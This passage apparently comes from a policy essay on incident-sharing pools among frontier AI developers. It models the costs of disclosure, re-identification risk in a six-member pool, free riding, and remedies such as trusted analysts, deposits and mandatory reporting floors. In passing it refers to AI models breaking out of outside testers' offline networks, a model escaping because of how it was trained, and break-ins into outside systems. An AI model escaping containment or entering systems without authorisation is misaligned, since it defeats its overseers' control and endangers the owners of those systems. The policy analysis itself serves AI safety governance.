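Incidents are private, so other members cannot easily tell why a member is quiet. It may have had little to report, may be hiding something, or may not know what its models did. OpenAI was apparently silent about the Medicare break-in at first because it did not yet know about it. Graded consent makes the problem worse, because if Developer A sends its reports only to B and D, Developer C cannot tell whether A contributes at all. The secretariat would have to count reports that most members never see, and the members would have to trust its count.

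### How easily six firms can identify one another

Anonymity is the easiest protection for a pool to offer, and it depends heavily on how many members the pool has. Vance, Lowry and Wilson, in *Using trust and anonymity to expand the use of anonymizing systems*, also link the appeal of systems that hide contributors' identities to how many organisations take part.

Suppose an anonymous report shows that the contributor runs its own test network, as half of all firms do, and uses a particular piece of software, as a tenth do. If the two traits are unrelated, one firm in 20 has both. Among 5,000 members, about 250 firms match, so a reader learns almost nothing about who sent the report.

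Among six members, the contributor matches, and each of the other five has a 5% chance of matching too. The chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A reader at Developer B knows that B did not send the report, so only four other firms could be mistaken for the contributor. That gives B about an 81% chance of identifying the contributor.

Removing the right detail makes the contributor harder to identify. If the report leaves out the software, it fits half the firms, and B will on average have three candidates. Leaving out only the remark about the test network still gives B a 66% chance of identifying the contributor. Unfortunately, the software is likely to be the useful detail as well as the rare one, because other developers need to know which software to check.

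In practice, B would also know things not in the report, such as which rival had just postponed a launch or hired a security company. A pool would need about 100 members before these two details matched five firms besides the contributor, and frontier AI has fewer than 100 developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a government clearinghouse for reports on dangerous AI abilities and expects most early reports to come from five to 10 companies.

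### When a reluctant firm stays

In this example with invented numbers, Developer A has ten incidents a year, seven routine and three severe. It gains 20 units from its peers' reports if they are complete. A unit could be a million dollars or any other common measure.

At first the pool requires full disclosure, so every report goes to every member with A's name and a complete account. A loses 3 units per report in staff time, embarrassment and lost secrets, or 30 in total. A is 10 units worse off than it would be outside the pool, so it leaves.

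The pool then introduces graded consent. A now loses 1 unit on each routine report, because readers may use these reports only for repairs. A writes restricted summaries of the severe incidents and loses 2 units on each. Its total loss falls to 7 + 6 = 13 units. If A still gained 20 units from its peers, it would be 7 units ahead and would stay.

But A's peers have the same choices, and their severe reports also arrive as summaries. Suppose severe reports carried 14 of the 20 units, and a summary keeps a fraction s of that value. A now gains 6 + 14s. It stays only if this is at least 13, so s must be at least one half.

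Whether real summaries would pass that test depends on the kind of failure. The main lesson of the breakouts at outside testers is to check that a test network that should be offline really is, and a one-sentence summary could keep nearly all of that value. But if a model escaped because of how its developer had trained it, the useful part is the training method, which a developer would be least willing to share. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would leave training techniques, data and model architecture out of reports. That is sensible protection for trade secrets, but it could push s well below one half for the failures that other developers understand least.

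The threshold also moves quickly with the cost of a severe report.

| Cost to A of each severe summary | Share of the value that summaries must keep |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 29% |
| 2 units | 50% |
| 3 units | 71% |
| 4 units | 93% |
| 5 units | A leaves even if summaries keep everything |

A can lose less by sharing if it writes a vaguer summary, but the other five firms then get less detail. All six firms have this incentive, which also leads them to mark reports too restrictively. Each can decide sensibly about its own reports and still help push s so low that no firm wants to stay in the pool.

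Nothing so far prevents free riding. Suppose summaries keep three quarters of their value, so A gains 16.5 units from its peers. The last column of the next table adds a rule that a firm must send reports to receive anything, and must send both kinds to read the severe ones.

| What A sends | Cost | A's net gain with open access | A's net gain under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports and severe summaries | 13 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
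| Routine reports only | 7 | 9.5 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 16.5 | 0 |

With open access, A does best by sharing nothing. Raising s does not change this, because A is 13 units better off staying silent however good its peers' reports are. The Congressional Research Service described the same problem in *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, noting that no mechanism rewarded firms for sharing.

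A weak entry requirement changes little. If members had to submit only one incident, as MITRE requires, A could give up 1 unit by sending a routine report and come out 15.5 units ahead. And if all six members sent only routine reports, each would gain 6 units and lose 7, so members would slowly leave even though nobody was strictly free riding.

The rule makes full participation A's best choice, assuming the pool knows that A had three severe incidents. But if A reports one and hides two, the secretariat may never find out.

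### Remedies and their weaknesses

One way to make reporting less harmful to a developer is to delay rivals' access to the report. Developer A could file its account at once but let rivals read it only after A has repaired the fault or launched the model. By then the report is less useful to a competitor's sales team, and older information usually carries less antitrust risk. But the delay also makes the report less useful for safety. If OpenAI had privately warned other developers about its hijacked software service on 5 July, they would have known 16 days before its public announcement. A 16-day delay would have eliminated that lead. It would be better for A to send a two-line warning about the software immediately and the full account later, but this works only when A already knows the cause.

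Pooled summaries hide a contributor by combining its report with others. The secretariat might publish a lesson only after three firms have reported the same kind of failure. Two would be too few, because each contributor could subtract its own incident and attribute the rest to the other. In a pool of six, three matching reports may take a very long time to arrive. If each developer has a one in ten chance of a given failure in any quarter, and the failures are independent, three or more developers will have it in the same quarter about 1.6% of the time, or roughly once every 16 years. Failures with a shared cause are an exception. The fault at the testing company Irregular affected several developers, so a pooled summary could have described it without identifying any of them. Rare failures at a single company would go unpublished, and those may include the most dangerous ones.

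#### A trusted analyst

An analyst who reads the original reports can remove names, ask one developer what it left out, check whether another has seen something similar, and vouch for an unsigned report. Jisc's *information sharing learning from social networks* (2016) notes that vouching for hidden sources needs a well-resourced central body, which is one reason ISAC membership can be expensive.

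*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that a government office with 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The Frontier Model Forum's total operating revenue in 2025 was $3 million, so a similar office would be a large expense for the Forum, though a small one for its members.

The greater weakness is that the analyst sees everything a developer submits. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services said that CERT, a government-sponsored center that collected reports of software flaws, had passed the company's information to third parties. The company feared that competitors could get the information and cut its ties with CERT, a rare documented example of a contributor leaving because it no longer trusted the intermediary. Gal-Or and Ghose recount this case and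 another in which a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. An analyst for AI developers would hold far more sensitive material and would be an obvious target for thieves and subpoenas.

Choosing the analyst would also be difficult. A testing company such as Irregular has the technical knowledge but earns money from the developers it would be reporting on. A government agency doesn't depend on their money, but firms may fear that it would share their information with other agencies. A small independent staff, funded by equal dues and barred from working for any member for a few years after leaving, would largely avoid both problems, but it might struggle to hire people who could earn much more at the member companies.

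#### Minimum contributions

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. They also suggest that each firm pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if it takes part in good faith. In the example above, A saves 13 units by staying silent under open access, so the deposit at risk would have to be larger than that. For a company with billions in revenue, the money may matter less than the embarrassment of losing it.

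Somebody would still have to judge good faith, because a firm could meet a quota with trivial reports. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) compares scores based on the volume of threat indicators with scores based on whether the indicators are correct. A similar score for AI incidents could be based on whether any reader changed something because of the report. But the contributor's competitors would have to supply that information, and they might understate how useful the report was.

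A quota could also discourage firms from joining. According to *Trust and Collaboration to Enhance Cybersecurity*, members of sharing organisations rated having no requirement to share as highly as industry specialisation, and rated only broad membership higher. The pool also should not punish a careful developer for having no severe incidents to report. It could let such a firm contribute near misses, the results of a search through its test records, or a fix that others can use. These contributions would be useful to other members, although a firm trying to hide an incident could make them too.

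#### Compulsory reporting as a floor

A legal duty to report severe incidents would reduce what a developer gains by hiding them. Suppose the law required A to report its three severe incidents to an authority. A would already have investigated them and written them up, so sharing each one with its peers might cost 1 unit instead of 2. Its total cost in the pool would fall to 10, and it would stay as long as summaries kept at least two sevenths of their value. The authority could also tell the secretariat how many severe incidents each member had reported, which would make it much harder for A to share one and hide two.

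*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes its central reporting system as a minimum and expects private channels to exist alongside it. It would combine a duty to report with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, would give trusted government bodies the contributor's name and show other developers an anonymous version. Other developers might still identify the contributor, but the government bodies could follow up with the right firm.

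A company with a duty to report can meet the deadline with a document that lawyers have stripped of anything useful. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) treats quality as a separate problem even when the law compels insurers to share. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously, which is another reason to require regular searches of test records.

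Naghizadeh and Liu describe a 2015 analysis by Laube and Böhme, which found that compulsory breach reporting, enforced by audits and penalties, improves overall welfare only under certain conditions, including firms that depend heavily on one another's security and low costs of disclosure. AI developers may meet the first condition when they use the same testers and software. The second is less certain, but graded consent could help by limiting what competitors learn from a report that the authorities already have.

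The floor would also have to be low enough to cover incidents that actually occur. None of the breakouts of 2026 clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, so under that law A could have stayed silent about all of them. A lower floor that covered every unauthorised entry into an outside system would include the break-ins, but it might still exclude the misuse of a software service that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.
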